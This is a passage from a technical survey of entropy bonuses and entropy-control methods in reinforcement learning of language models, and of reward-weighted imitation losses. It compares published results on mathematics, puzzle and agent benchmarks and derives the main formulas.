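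The bound shows the direction of each factor's effect, but it is far too loose to predict how much a language model loses. One of Shen's experiments used a coefficient of 0.002 and answers of up to 3,072 tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000, the bias term is then about 73 minus $0.002\log K$, on a scale where the highest reward is 1. It would fall below 1 only if about 85% of the vocabulary were acceptable at every position. The constant $C$ is no more helpful, because it includes the square of the smallest probability that the policy gives any token, and that probability is at most 1 in 150,000. The measured effect of the bonus in that experiment was a fraction of a percentage point.

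Shen also tested the effect of scarcity in an artificial task where the policy chose one of 100,000 actions. Between 1 and 15 actions earned a reward of 1, another 500 earned 0.2, and the rest earned nothing. The starting policy slightly favoured the best actions and 500 random others, to imitate a pretrained model. Averaged over 20 runs, the bonus helped when there were 10 or 15 best actions but not when there were 5 or 1.

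This supports the claim that scarcity matters, though probably not through the bias term. Shen searched over many coefficients, and the best were between 0.0005 and 0.0007. These values keep the bias below 0.01, so the bonus barely changes the optimum. More likely, a bonus small enough to avoid doing harm couldn't provide enough exploration to find one good action among 100,000.

### Longer answers, larger losses

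Huang, Lu and colleagues (*TRE*, 2026) tested whether the bonus works less well as answers get longer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. They varied the maximum answer length and used bonus coefficients of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01.

At the shortest limits, 512 tokens for MATH and 32 for Countdown, the two smaller entropy coefficients improved accuracy, but the largest lowered it by 30 percentage points on Countdown. As the limit rose, plain PPO kept improving, up to 57.0% on MATH and 64.1% on Countdown, but the benefit of the bonus disappeared. From 4,096 tokens on, all three coefficients lowered accuracy on MATH. On Countdown with 512 tokens, even the smallest no longer helped, and the largest lowered accuracy by 64.1 points, to essentially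 zero.

Their explanation is that errors accumulate. Suppose the bonus moves a share $\epsilon$ of the probability to invalid tokens at each step, and one invalid token ruins the answer. The chance that an answer of $T$ tokens survives is then

$$(1-\epsilon)^T.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the formula gives 97% for 32 tokens, 60% for 512 and 2% for 4,096. This matches the direction of the results and explains why a coefficient that is safe for short answers can be harmful for long ones.

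However, the assumption that one bad token is fatal is doubtful. A wrong digit can ruin a calculation, but a model can also correct a mistake or carry on after an odd word. The measured loss of accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that valid long reasoning becomes "statistically impossible". In the paper's main comparison, with a coefficient of 0.001 and up to 8,192 tokens on MATH, accuracy fell only from 57.0% to 56.6%. If the bonus had no benefits to offset the damage and answers averaged 500 tokens, the formula would give an $\epsilon$ of about 0.000014. At that rate, the great majority of long answers would contain no bad token.

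The test procedure complicates the explanation further. During training the model sampled from its full distribution, but in the tests it sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability. That rule removes rare invalid tokens almost completely, so a small leak of probability to them cannot have lowered the test scores by putting them in the test answers. The leak more plausibly lowered scores through training, where stray tokens spoil some otherwise correct answers and make the reward noisier. In the extreme case on Countdown, the bonus may have flattened the distribution so much that the 70% rule no longer kept nonsense out.

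### The same coefficient on different data

Even with the model and the coefficient fixed, the effect of the bonus depends on the training problems. *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), Mistral AI's report on its first reasoning models, describes two runs with a 3-billion-parameter model. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the model trained only on mathematics, but exploded with the same coefficient when the training problems also included code. Raising the upper clipping limit instead worked on both datasets, keeping entropy up on mathematics alone and letting it decline on the mixture. Mistral dropped the bonus and adjusted the clipping limit by hand between 26% and 28%.

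The covariance account of entropy may explain why this happens. The bonus pushes entropy up, while the rewards usually push it down by an amount that depends on how strongly a token's probability correlates with its success. That correlation differs between datasets, so no single coefficient balances the two on all of them. Standard GRPO adds more variation by rescaling the rewards within each group. After rescaling, right and wrong answers differ by 2.0 when four of eight answers are right, but by 3.0 when only one is, so the same bonus is a third weaker relative to the rewards in the second case.

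The balance also shifts during a run. Shen trained with a constant coefficient and saw entropy hold steady at first, then fluctuate wildly after about 175 to 200 steps, while test scores stopped improving. In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues saw entropy spike after step 1,500. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that entropy collapsed under plain GRPO and exploded once the objective included a bonus.

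One possible cause of these late explosions is that GRPO gets no reward signal from prompts whose answers all score the same, so nothing opposes the bonus on those prompts unless the developers filter them out. These prompts become more common as the model masters its training problems. An explosion can then make itself worse, because a more random model gets every answer wrong on more prompts, and those prompts give no signal either.

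Trouble with the coefficient is widespread. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* cites seven studies in which the bonus was highly sensitive to it.

### Comparisons with and without the bonus

The bonus made little difference when the coefficient was small enough to avoid a collapse. The table compares mean accuracy with and without a plain bonus. The first four rows are averages over several mathematics benchmarks.

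| Experiment | Model and test | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, six benchmarks | 45.0% | 45.2% |
| Shen | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, six benchmarks | 61.6% | 62.5% |
| Shen | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six benchmarks | 51.4% | 51.5% |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, four benchmarks | 33.4% | 34.3% |
| Huang, Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 57.0% | 56.6% |
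| Huang, Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Countdown | 64.1% | 63.2% |
| Huang, Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH | 73.5% | 73.7% |
| Huang, Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 72.4% | 72.6% |

Accuracy rose in six cases and fell in two, always by less than one percentage point. Huang, Lu and colleagues also trained both of their models to write answers that a reward model of human preferences would score highly, and the bonus slightly lowered both models' scores. Shen reports that Cui and colleagues varied the size of the bonus on mathematics tasks and saw no change in validation accuracy. The self-adjusting bonus that Jin and colleagues used also barely changed average accuracy.

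Averages can hide differences between benchmarks. In all three of Shen's comparisons, the bonus lowered the score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, by 2.5 to 3.6 points. With four attempts per problem, 2.5 points is three answers out of 120, so each drop could easily be chance. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' experiment, the bonus raised accuracy on the same problems from 11.9% to 16.0%. They had raised the upper clipping limit in the runs with and without the bonus, so their model was in no danger of entropy collapse in either. With the bonus, their pass@k scores rose on two benchmarks, stayed the same on one and fell slightly on another.

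The bonus did speed up training in Shen's experiments. With it, his first model matched plain GRPO's best score after 49 hours of GPU time instead of 57, and his second after 215 hours instead of 237. This agrees with his theory's prediction of faster convergence. Shen concluded, as did Huang, Lu and colleagues, that the bonus should cover only tokens to which the model already assigns a high probability.

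In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report the clearest gain from a plain bonus. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base using GRPO with several entropy coefficients, separately on easy school problems from GSM8K and hard problems from the AIME and AMC competitions. As the coefficient increased, accuracy rose on the hard problems but fell on the easy ones. At a coefficient of 0.1, however, accuracy dropped suddenly on both and the answers became much longer.

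The way GRPO learns may explain this split. A more varied sample is more likely to include the first success that the model can learn from on a hard problem, but on an easy problem, where most answers are already right, extra variety mainly adds mistakes. Shen's scores fell on AIME, the hardest benchmark, but this does not contradict the explanation, because he trained the first of his models on MATH problems of mixed difficulty and used AIME only as a test. A bonus can help a model find its first solutions to the problems it trains on without improving its performance on harder problems it has never seen.

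## Adjusted entropy bonuses and other ways to control entropy

Researchers have adjusted the entropy bonus so that it covers fewer tokens, changes strength during training, or applies to only some of the model's answers. Other methods drop the bonus and control entropy by changing how the policy learns from its rewards. In published tests, most adjusted bonuses beat the plain one, usually by less than two percentage points of accuracy. Several methods without a bonus improve pass@k but not mean accuracy.

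### Restricting the bonus to likely tokens

Huang, Lu and colleagues designed trust region entropy (TRE) to keep the bonus away from nonsense tokens. At each position, TRE considers only the $n$ most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. If $q$ is the rescaled distribution and $N$ is the size of the vocabulary, the bonus pays for

$$\frac{\log N}{\log n}\,H(q)$$

instead of the full entropy, and pays nothing when $n = 1$. The fraction gives the small set the same maximum entropy as the whole vocabulary.

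One version, TRE-K, uses the same $n$ at every position. The other, TRE-P, adds tokens in order of probability until their total probability reaches $P$. If one token has 99.9% of the probability and every alternative is nonsense, TRE-P with $P = 0.99$ includes only that token and gives no bonus, while TRE-K with $n = 2$ still raises the second token's probability. This may explain why TRE-K was unstable on the equation puzzle Countdown, where the average probability of the model's top token fell to about 0.67 in mid-training, compared with about 0.99 under plain PPO.

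TRE does not completely prevent nonsense, because when the bonus lowers the top token's logit, some of the probability that token loses goes to tokens outside the set.

With a coefficient of 0.001, TRE-P raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 57.0% to 58.3% on MATH and from 64.1% to 67.0% on Countdown. The plain bonus with the same coefficient lowered both scores. However, the two bonuses differ in strength at the same coefficient. For $n = 2$ and a vocabulary of 150,000, the fraction is about 17, so TRE-K's coefficient of 0.001 acts like 0.017 on the entropy of the two tokens. Extra strength alone cannot explain the gains, since the plain bonus did worse with a coefficient of 0.01 than with 0.001.

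Huang, Lu and colleagues tried three values each of $n$ and $P$ on the smaller model, and their main results use the best ones. On Countdown, less favourable choices such as $n = 10$ (65.0%) and $P = 0.999$ (65.7%) still beat plain PPO. TRE-P also raised the average score on a human-preference task from 3.24 to 3.88. But the same reward model provided both the training rewards and the test scores, so the rise could be overoptimisation.

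Shen's method, AEnt, also leaves out unlikely tokens, measuring entropy after dropping the least likely third of the vocabulary (a quarter in his second experiment). Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, AEnt beat the plain bonus by 1.6 points with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 1.9 points with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

Dropping tokens probably does not explain these gains. As written, the rule still keeps about 100,000 of 150,000 tokens, and the dropped tokens had almost no probability. The logarithm of the vocabulary size falls only from 11.9 to 11.5, which reduces the entropy bias in Shen's bound by about 3%. AEnt also adjusts its coefficient during training, but a constant coefficient gave similar test scores in a direct comparison.

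AEnt did keep improving for longer. With AEnt, the first model reached its best score after 69 hours of GPU time, compared with 52 hours for the plain bonus and 57 for GRPO. Shen chose each method's best checkpoint by its test score, which probably inflates all three methods' reported scores.

### Adjusting the strength during training

A coefficient that suits the start of a run can be wrong later. The developers of Skywork-OR1, an open reasoning model, therefore let the measured entropy set the coefficient. Jin and colleagues describe the rule as follows, where $H_k$ is the entropy at step $k$, $\delta$ is the target and $\Delta$ is a small constant:

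$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } H_k < \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + \Delta & \text{if } H_k < \delta \\ c_k - \Delta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The bonus applies only when entropy is below the target, and it gets stronger at every step until entropy recovers. AEnt instead changes its coefficient in proportion to how far entropy lies outside a band. In Shen's first experiment, the band ran from 0.15 to 0.24, and the coefficient had to stay between 0.0006 and 0.009. Within those limits, an entropy of 0.05 raised the coefficient by 0.0002 per step.

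Both rules weaken the bonus when entropy is high, which should prevent the late entropy explosions seen with fixed coefficients. But developers have to choose a target entropy, and the results can be sensitive to it. When Jin and colleagues lowered the target from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting entropy of 0.37 nats to 0.2, mean accuracy in mathematics fell from 45.4% to 43.1%, below that of ordinary GRPO.

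Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA had the same difficulty. In *Scaling Up RL*, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with four versions of GRPO: an ordinary one, one with a KL penalty of 0.0001, one with a raised upper clipping limit, and one with a bonus that switched on when entropy fell below a target. All three additions reduced entropy collapse. The bonus was the most flexible but needed a carefully calibrated target, so the team combined the other two. They published training curves for this comparison but no benchmark scores, so it is better evidence about stability than about accuracy.

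Even the recipe they chose contains a tiny entropy bonus, as part of the KL penalty. The penalty eventually held back learning as the policy moved away from the reference model, so the team periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy.

### Multi-turn agents and separate modes

An agent that acts over many turns uses the same weights in every turn and may get no reward until the end. In *EPO*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that such an agent's entropy swung up and down under PPO instead of collapsing. They first tried an entropy bonus that was stronger in early turns than in later ones, but it did worse than a uniform bonus.

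Their method, EPO, averages entropy over the tokens in each turn and then over turns, so a long turn counts no more than a short one. It also penalises tokens whose entropy $H$ is far from $\bar H$, the average over all earlier training steps:

$$\max(0,\; \kappa_l \bar H - H) + \max(0,\; H - \kappa_r \bar H).$$

If $\bar H$ were 0.6 nats and the bounds $\kappa_l$ and $\kappa_r$ were 0.5 and 2, tokens with entropy between 0.3 and 1.2 nats would incur no penalty. The penalty's weight starts high and declines during training. A possible drawback is that the penalty, which applies to each token separately, also raises entropy where the model should be nearly certain, such as in the middle of a command.

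Xu and colleagues tested EPO on ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, and ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The table gives average success rates over three runs on familiar kinds of tasks.

| Task and model | Algorithm | Without EPO | With EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 38.4% | 96.8% |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-3B | PPO | 72.3% | 73.4% |
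| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 63.3% | 75.8% |

The very large gain in the first row is largely due to a weak baseline, since GRPO reached 81.6% on the same task without any bonus. PPO with EPO still finished well above GRPO. The averages also obscure a drop on ALFWorld, where PPO's best success rate during training, averaged over the runs, fell from 95.8% to 85.4% with EPO.

Removing the smoothing penalty but keeping the averaged entropy term gives the closest comparison with a plain bonus. On ScienceWorld, success then levelled off at 50–60%, compared with 80–100% for the full method. The bonus alone seems to have helped PPO somewhat, but most of the gain came from keeping entropy steady.

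Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Split*, wanted the exploration that a bonus brings without its cost in accuracy. They trained one model to answer in two modes. In normal mode it gets an ordinary prompt and the ordinary GRPO advantage. In high-entropy mode, an extra instruction tells the model to explore unusual lines of thought, and the advantage becomes

$$\hat A + \eta\,\text{clip}\big(B,\, -|\hat A|/2,\, |\hat A|/2\big).$$

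Here $B$ is high for tokens to which both modes assign low probability. According to the covariance account, giving unlikely tokens extra advantage raises entropy. Each mode generates half the sampled answers and trains on all of them, so training takes about 1.4 times as long as with GRPO.

With $\eta = 0.03$, the added term changes an advantage by at most 1.5%, but entropy in the normal mode of Qwen3-1.7B ended at 0.57 nats, compared with 0.28 under GRPO. Average accuracy on mathematics, science and general knowledge questions was 56.8%, versus 56.6% for a plain bonus and 55.9% for GRPO. Raising $\eta$ to 0.10 cut accuracy to 49.2%, so the method is still sensitive to its coefficient.

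The high-entropy mode gave correct answers less often but solved more questions at least once in eight attempts. Qwen3-8B's mean accuracy fell from 75.2% in normal mode to 71.5% in high-entropy mode, while its best-of-eight accuracy rose from 84.9% to 86.5%. A GPT-5 judge also rated the high-entropy mode's stories as more creative. Adding the instruction without the special training hardly changed the model's behaviour. Yao and colleagues do not give best-of-eight scores for the plain bonus, so it is unknown whether a separate mode does better than a bonus on this measure.

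### Controlling entropy without a bonus

Raising the upper clipping limit, often called clip-higher, is the simplest alternative. It comes from DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, and lets the probabilities of rare tokens increase more. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained models for 2,000 steps, entropy was 0.34 nats with the raised limit but fell to 0.03 with the standard one.

Liu and colleagues got their best validation scores with an upper limit of 40%. Tightening the lower limit from 20% to 10% raised entropy but lowered scores, so not every way of raising entropy helps. Clip-higher has no entropy target either, and in Jin and colleagues' experiment it pushed entropy well above the starting level.

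Jin and colleagues found that tokens with positive advantage drive entropy down, so their own remedy, Positive-Advantage Reweighting, multiplies the loss on those tokens by a weight between 0 and 1. In the version that did best, the weight starts at 0, rises by 0.05 after each step in which entropy is at or above a target, and falls by 0.05 otherwise. The policy learns mainly from failures until its entropy is high enough, and then learns more from successes. With a target of 0.2 nats, entropy ended at 0.19.

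Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, use a similar idea with a rule from control engineering. They multiply positive advantages by $1 + a_t$ and negative ones by $1 - a_t$, but only for tokens with a probability above 95%. With a target entropy $H^*$, the adjustment is

$$a_t = K_p\,(H_t - H^*) + K_i \sum_{k<t} (H_k - H^*).$$

The settings were $K_p = 1$, $K_i = 0.01$ and $H^* = 0.1$. If entropy is 0.05, the first part is −0.05. If entropy was also 0.05 for the previous 100 steps, the sum adds another −0.05. Together, these make successes count 10% less and failures 10% more. With only the first part, entropy can settle away from the target, because the correction lasts only as long as the error does, whereas the sum keeps growing until the error disappears.

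Yang and colleagues proved that the first part is enough when every update uses fresh samples, but that the sum is necessary when the policy makes several updates on one batch. The sum also did better in their tests with several updates per batch, where accuracy averaged over six mathematics benchmarks was 49.3% for GRPO, 52.2% with only the first part and 54.7% with the sum.

With fresh samples, accuracy was 55.2% for GRPO, 56.9% for Skywork-OR1's adjustable bonus and 58.7% for EntroPIC. The share of problems solved at least once was 73.2%, 75.2% and 77.0%, respectively. Yang and colleagues did not test a fixed bonus. They note that developers still have to set the target by hand, and that EntroPIC may add little where fresh samples alone keep entropy stable.

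Entropy-based advantage shaping sounds like an entropy bonus but can have the opposite effect. In their GRPO runs, Cheng, Huang and colleagues replaced each token's advantage with

$$\hat A_t + \min\big(0.4\,H_t,\; |\hat A_t|/2\big).$$

The training code treats $H_t$ as a fixed number, so the term changes how much the policy learns from each token but does not directly reward it for raising entropy. In the earlier example, correct answers had an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. Where entropy is 1 nat, the method changes these to +2.13 and −0.29. It reinforces successes more and punishes failures less, the reverse of Positive-Advantage Reweighting, so entropy should fall.

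Entropy did fall, to 0.17 nats compared with 0.34 for the baseline, and Jin and colleagues also found slightly lower entropy with this method. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, however, the method raised entropy. In their own method, they estimate entropy from the probability of the sampled token. If they did the same here, the term would give extra reward to unlikely tokens, which could explain the difference.

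Cheng, Huang and colleagues' method beat a plain entropy bonus on pass@k in all four of their mathematics benchmarks. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B trained with the method solved 56.7% of problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 50.0% when trained with the bonus and 46.7% when trained with neither. The model had solved 66.7% before any reinforcement learning, so the method recovered only part of what training had lost.

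### Comparisons on common ground

The table compares mean accuracy in the experiments that included a plain bonus. Each row uses the same model, training data and test for all three scores.

| Method | Model and test | No bonus | Plain bonus | Adjusted method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRE-P | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 57.0% | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| TRE-P | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Countdown | 64.1% | 63.2% | 67.0% |
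| TRE-P | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH | 73.5% | 73.7% | 74.3% |
| TRE-P | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 72.4% | 72.6% | 75.3% |
| AEnt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, six benchmarks | 45.0% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| AEnt | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, six benchmarks | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.4% |
| Policy Split, normal mode | Qwen3-1.7B, mixed questions | 55.9% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| Policy Split, normal mode | Qwen3-4B, mixed questions | 70.0% | 70.6% | 71.8% |
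| Policy Split, normal mode | Qwen3-8B, mixed questions | 74.3% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| Advantage shaping | Qwen2.5-7B, four benchmarks | 33.4% | 34.3% | 35.2% |

The adjusted method beats the plain bonus in every row, but each comparison comes from the researchers who invented the method, and they had more reason to tune it than to tune the plain bonus. The largest gains are on Countdown, a narrow puzzle. Yao and colleagues, who tested advantage shaping independently, also found that it beat the plain bonus, but by a smaller margin of 0.2 to 0.4 points on their three models.

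Jin and colleagues compared more methods on a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but did not include a fixed entropy bonus. All the runs in the next table trained only on mathematics, with four updates per batch. The last column averages scores on a coding benchmark and an instruction-following benchmark. Clip-Cov, by Cui and colleagues, excludes from the update the few tokens that lower entropy most. Their other method, KL-Cov, penalises changes to those tokens' probabilities.

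| Method | Final entropy (nats) | Mean accuracy, mathematics | pass@64, mathematics | Mean accuracy, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 21.1% |
| Adjustable bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 18.0% |
| Raised upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 18.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 19.5% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 19.2% |
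| Positive-Advantage Reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 19.4% |
| Random positive tokens left out | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% | 19.8% |
| Advantage shaping | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% | 20.5% |

In this experiment, higher entropy mainly improved pass@64. The raised clipping limit, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov increased pass@64 by 2.5 to 4.6 points without improving mean accuracy. Positive-Advantage Reweighting and the adjustable bonus also raised mean accuracy, but by less than one point. The gains in pass@64 are uncertain too, because two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each, and solving one more problem on either raises the five-benchmark average by 0.7 points.

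Simple measures did almost as well as the elaborate ones. Leaving out a small random selection of positive-advantage tokens raised pass@64 by nearly two points. Ordinary GRPO, with one update per batch instead of four, matched KL-Cov and beat every other method in the table except Clip-Cov.

None of the methods beat ordinary GRPO on the other tasks, and the two with the highest final entropy did worst. Yao and colleagues also trained only on mathematics, but their method, Policy Split, beat GRPO at all three model sizes on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. It beat the plain bonus in five of those six comparisons. Their models were already strong reasoners before this training, whereas Jin and colleagues started from a base model, which may explain some of the difference in results.

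All scores in these two tables come from Qwen models, except for one DeepSeek model that was itself built on Qwen. Jin and colleagues report that their findings extend to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also tried Llama models, but the models stopped writing out their reasoning within a few iterations of ordinary PPO or GRPO, before the choice of entropy method could matter.

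## Reward-weighted imitation

The recorded responses used in reward-weighted imitation can come from people, a stronger model or the policy itself. Their source largely determines whether the loss makes the model's output more or less varied.

### Deriving the loss

Suppose a policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ has written several responses to a prompt, and each response $y$ has an advantage $A(y)$. A cautious improvement raises the average advantage without moving far from the old policy:

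$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[A(y)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{old}}).$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets the price of moving away, and is unrelated to the sampling temperature. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so $A(y) - \tau\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y))$ has the same value for every response. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{A(y)/\tau},$$

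where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy under an entropy bonus has the same form, with the uniform distribution in place of the old policy.

Nobody can list every possible response and set its probability, so training fits the network to $\pi^*$ by maximum likelihood. That would normally require samples from $\pi^*$, but samples from the old policy will do if each one counts in proportion to $e^{A(y)/\tau}$:

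$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\log\pi_\theta(y)] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[e^{A(y)/\tau}\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The right-hand side is weighted imitation: an ordinary supervised loss on each recorded response, multiplied by a weight.

If the old policy was equally likely to write three responses with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, then at a temperature of 0.5 the exponentials of reward divided by temperature are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Subtracting the average reward from all three rewards doesn't change the weights, because they depend only on the differences between rewards. A temperature of 0.1 puts 99% of the weight on the best response, while a temperature of 5 gives nearly equal weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30.

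Maximum likelihood minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_\theta)$, which is large when the target assigns high probability to a response that the model rarely gives. This pushes the model towards covering every good response. The usual KL penalty has the model first and the reference second, and it penalises a model less for dropping some of the alternatives.

### Choosing the weights

Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal introduced reward-weighted regression in 2007 for learning robot control. In 2019, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues replaced the reward with the advantage in advantage-weighted regression. This change matters when prompts vary in difficulty. Suppose two responses to an easy prompt score 0.9 and 0.8, and two to a hard prompt score 0.3 and 0.1. With rewards in the exponent and a temperature of 0.1, the hard prompt gets only 0.2% of the total weight. With advantages, it gets 58%, and its better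 response has the largest weight of the four.

Self-imitation, as Oh and colleagues designed it for games in 2018, gives weight only to actions that turned out better than expected. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is simpler, the model writes many responses, a filter removes those that don't score above a threshold, and the model trains on the remaining ones with equal weight.

The reward itself can also serve as the weight, provided it is never negative. This version follows from the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$, applied to the ratio between the new and old probabilities:

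$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\,r(y)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}[r(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)] + \text{constant}.$$

Increasing the right-hand side raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is exact when the new policy matches the old one and loosens as the two policies move apart.

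The table applies each rule to the three responses from the example, with weights scaled to sum to 1.

| Method | Weight before scaling | Rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Reward as weight | $r$ | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |
| Exponential, temperature 0.5 | $e^{A/\tau}$ | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Self-imitation, expected return 0.5 | $\max(R-V,0)$ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Rejection sampling, full marks only | 1 or 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

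None of these weights is negative. A bad response gets little or no weight, but unlike a policy gradient, the loss never directly lowers its probability. The loss also has no clipping, so it can keep raising a rare token's probability after PPO or GRPO would have stopped.

*Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses reward-weighted imitation as the whole objective. Its agents hold short question-answering conversations of a fixed length, in which they either reason about possible answers or ask a clarifying question. They learn offline from conversations collected beforehand, each with a reward.

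Mukherjee and colleagues compared this with methods based on supervised fine-tuning and on direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. They report major gains in reward and language quality, with fewer settings to tune. An agent trained this way cannot exploit a user simulator during training, because it never talks to one. But the method can only reweight existing conversations, and the comparison with other offline methods doesn't show whether the agent would have learned more from live practice.

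### Why the source of the responses matters

Let $q$ be the distribution of next tokens in the recorded data, after weighting, and $\pi$ the model's own distribution. On average, imitation changes the logit of token $a$ in proportion to

$$q(a) - \pi(a).$$

The loss therefore pulls the policy towards the data. It raises entropy if the data are more varied than the policy and lowers it if they are less varied.

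If a model imitates all its own fresh samples with equal weight, $q$ equals $\pi$ and the average change is zero. Imitating only the successful samples can shift the distribution. In the earlier example, the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and answers succeed 60% of the time after the first token and 30% after the others. Among the successful answers, the proportions are 0.82, 0.12 and 0.06, so fitting them exactly lowers the model's entropy from 0.80 nats to 0.58. If the success rates were swapped, entropy would rise to 0.98 nats. Imitating its own successes narrows a model's output when its most probable choices are also the ones that work best, which is the usual case.

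The narrowing gets worse if the model repeatedly fits the weighted responses and writes new ones. In the case with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the best response's share rises from 0.33 to 0.67, 0.87 and 0.95 over three rounds, and entropy falls from 1.10 nats to 0.21. In general, $n$ rounds at temperature $\tau$ have the same effect as one round at $\tau/n$, so even a high temperature leads to collapse if the rounds continue.

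When the responses come from a fixed outside set, such as three written by people, the target stays at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 throughout training, and its entropy stays at 0.83 nats. If the policy has nearly collapsed to 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, imitating this target lowers the first logit and raises the other two. Successful responses stored from early in training can help in the same way, because the policy was broader then.

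This argument for outside data depends on the data being broad. A dataset with a single answer per prompt contains none of the alternatives, and a model trained on it for many passes can memorise it. Answers from one other language model may also be quite uniform.

In *DeReason*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on science questions, either with reinforcement learning alone or with supervised training first, on answers from a related instruction-tuned model. Entropy at the start of reinforcement learning was about 2.0 without the supervised stage and 0.30 with it, so imitating outside answers had greatly narrowed the range of the model's outputs. During reinforcement learning, however, the entropy of the model trained without the supervised stage fell below 0.10 and ended lower than that of the model trained with it.

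Hu and colleagues used imitation only before reinforcement learning, so their experiment does not test an imitation loss applied throughout reinforcement learning. It does show that lower starting entropy does not always lead to lower final entropy. Accuracy was also higher with imitation. Across four reasoning benchmarks, it averaged 37.6% with reinforcement learning alone, 41.8% with supervised training alone, and 43.8% with supervised training on easy problems followed by reinforcement learning on hard ones.

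Outside data can also teach behaviour that does not suit the model. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to copy the successful episodes of a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the small models bought a suitable product in 24% to 43% of episodes before training, but in only 15% to 19% afterwards. Gemma succeeded in 53%. Zeng and colleagues describe a failure in which the small models kept searching until they ran out of turns, without buying anything. They had apparently learned to explore like Gemma but not when to stop.

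The same kind of copying improved all three models on airline and retail customer service tasks from τ²-Bench. Zeng and colleagues then continued training one of them with GRPO. It reached a higher training reward than a model that started GRPO without the copying stage, but the two did equally well on held-out tasks. They suspect that copying had taught solutions specific to the training tasks, which reinforcement learning then amplified. Imitation contributed to overfitting in this case, though the result covers only one model in one environment.

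### An early case in dialogue systems

Researchers used outside data to restrain reinforcement learning long before language-model agents. In *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning of Dialogue Policies from Fixed Data Sets*, Henderson, Lemon and Georgila (2008) trained a flight-booking system on 1,683 recorded conversations between people and eight earlier systems. The policy chose among 74 actions, such as asking for the destination city. It earned up to 100 points for completing the task, up to 100 more if the user believed the task was complete, and smaller amounts for good questionnaire ratings. It lost one point per system action.

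The data were sparse relative to the more than $10^{386}$ possible states that the description of a conversation allowed, and 61% of the system's turns occurred in states that appeared only once. Reinforcement learning estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. When there is little data, the estimates are mostly guesses, so this favours actions whose rewards are overestimated.

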